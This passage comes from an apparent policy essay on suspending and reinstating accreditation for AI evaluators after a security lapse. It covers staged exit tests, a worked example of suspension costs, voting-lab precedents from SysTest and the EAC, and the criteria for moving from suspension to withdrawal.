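On 6 September the accreditor can stop approving individual engagements. If the evaluator also wants to use unguarded models on its own machines, it has to demonstrate the controls there separately, because stage 3 did not test those controls.

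The dates are the earliest on which the evaluator can move to the next stage, and it must also meet the current stage's requirements. Suppose staff detect only 17 of the 20 misused keys in stage 1, missing three that were used on a Saturday, when nobody was on call. The evaluator arranges weekend cover and passes a new set of 20 trials two weeks later. Stage 2 then starts on 10 May, and every later date is also delayed by two weeks.

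One objection to this order is that good conduct with public models is weak evidence of good conduct in more sensitive work. METR's rules, for example, were deliberately looser for public models. The objection holds for controls that exist only in the sensitive work, so each exit test has to examine something the next stage relies on. Stage 1 tests whether staff notice a stolen key, an ability that matters more when the model has no safeguards.

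Stage 2 also requires a developer willing to share its models, and an accreditor can't force one to. According to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. That may have had nothing to do with the July incident, but an evaluator without access to a developer's models couldn't pass stage 2. In that case, the accreditor should offer a mock engagement, in which the evaluator handles a public model as though it were secret and an assessor plays the developer.

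### When the repair fails

A failed exit test is much less serious than a failure in real work, so the evaluator should normally stay at its current stage, correct the fault and retake the test. If the same control fails a second time, the original diagnosis was probably wrong, and the evaluator should return to the first condition and establish the cause again before attempting another repair.

The automatic suspension rule applies if the original failure recurs during real work, but a different failure needs its own assessment. For example, if an evaluator's key store is sound but its staff send a transcript to the wrong developer, returning the evaluator to stage 1 might achieve nothing.

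### What a return costs a small evaluator

Suspended laboratories can lose customers quickly. On 6 November 2008, six days after the EAC suspended SysTest, the manufacturer Unisyn asked to move a voting system to another laboratory. Four days later, Hancock (2008) told the company in *Request to Change VSTL* that the EAC agreed. Unisyn could not move back without the EAC's written permission. On 4 March 2009, the day before the EAC lifted the suspension, another manufacturer, Election Systems & Software, cited it in a request to change laboratories. Hancock approved that move too.

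Staging reduces the loss. Suppose the invented evaluator normally earns $60,000 a week, with 40% from public models, 30% from unreleased models with safeguards and 30% from models without them. If it stayed fully suspended until 7 June, it would lose 14 × $60,000 = $840,000. With the staged return, it loses:

- $240,000 in the first four weeks, when it can do no work
- 4 × $36,000 = $144,000 in stage 1
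- 6 × $18,000 = $108,000 in stage 2

The total is $492,000, about 41% less. This figure assumes that customers come back as soon as the accreditor allows it, which SysTest's experience makes doubtful, and leaves out the cost of repairs and outside testers.

METR had about 30 staff when it described its controls for the SOC 2 audit, and smaller evaluators may have nobody who works only on security. An accreditor can help by keeping a pool of assessors and paying them from fees shared by all evaluators and developers. It can also accept one good penetration test as covering an evaluator's work with several developers, so that the evaluator doesn't pay for the same test repeatedly. But it shouldn't lower the pass mark for evaluators with less money, since a key stolen from them is just as dangerous. A small evaluator may do better to give up access to unguarded models permanently, or use them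 only on developers' systems, than to pay for controls it will rarely need.

### When suspension should become withdrawal

A suspension without a final date can turn into a withdrawal that nobody has to justify. The US accreditor A2LA usually withdraws accreditation when a suspended organisation has not met the conditions for reinstatement, according to its *Suspensions and Withdrawals*.

The EAC's timetable is a reasonable starting point. SysTest had 20 days to request a hearing or a chance to correct its failings. If it did neither, the commissioners would decide whether to revoke its accreditation. If it agreed a plan and then failed to follow it, the EAC would give written notice ending the repair process, and SysTest would have 10 days to challenge revocation.

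For the invented evaluator, the accreditor could require a repair plan by 29 March and set 6 December, three months after the planned end of stage 3, as the final date. It should begin withdrawal earlier if:

- the evaluator submits no credible plan
- it gives false evidence in an exit test
- the repaired control fails again in real work, and the evaluator can't explain why

The time limit should pause while the evaluator is waiting for an assessor or for a developer to provide a model. The accreditor also has to say what happens if the accreditation expires during the suspension. SysTest's EAC accreditation was due to expire on 28 February 2009, while it was still suspended, and would have lapsed if the company had not applied for renewal on time.

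An evaluator that misses a final date should not always lose its whole accreditation. If the invented evaluator passes stages 1 and 2 but can't pass stage 3 by December, the accreditor should restore accreditation for the work it has shown it can do safely and withdraw only its recognition for models without safeguards. The evaluator can reapply for that recognition when it has new evidence.
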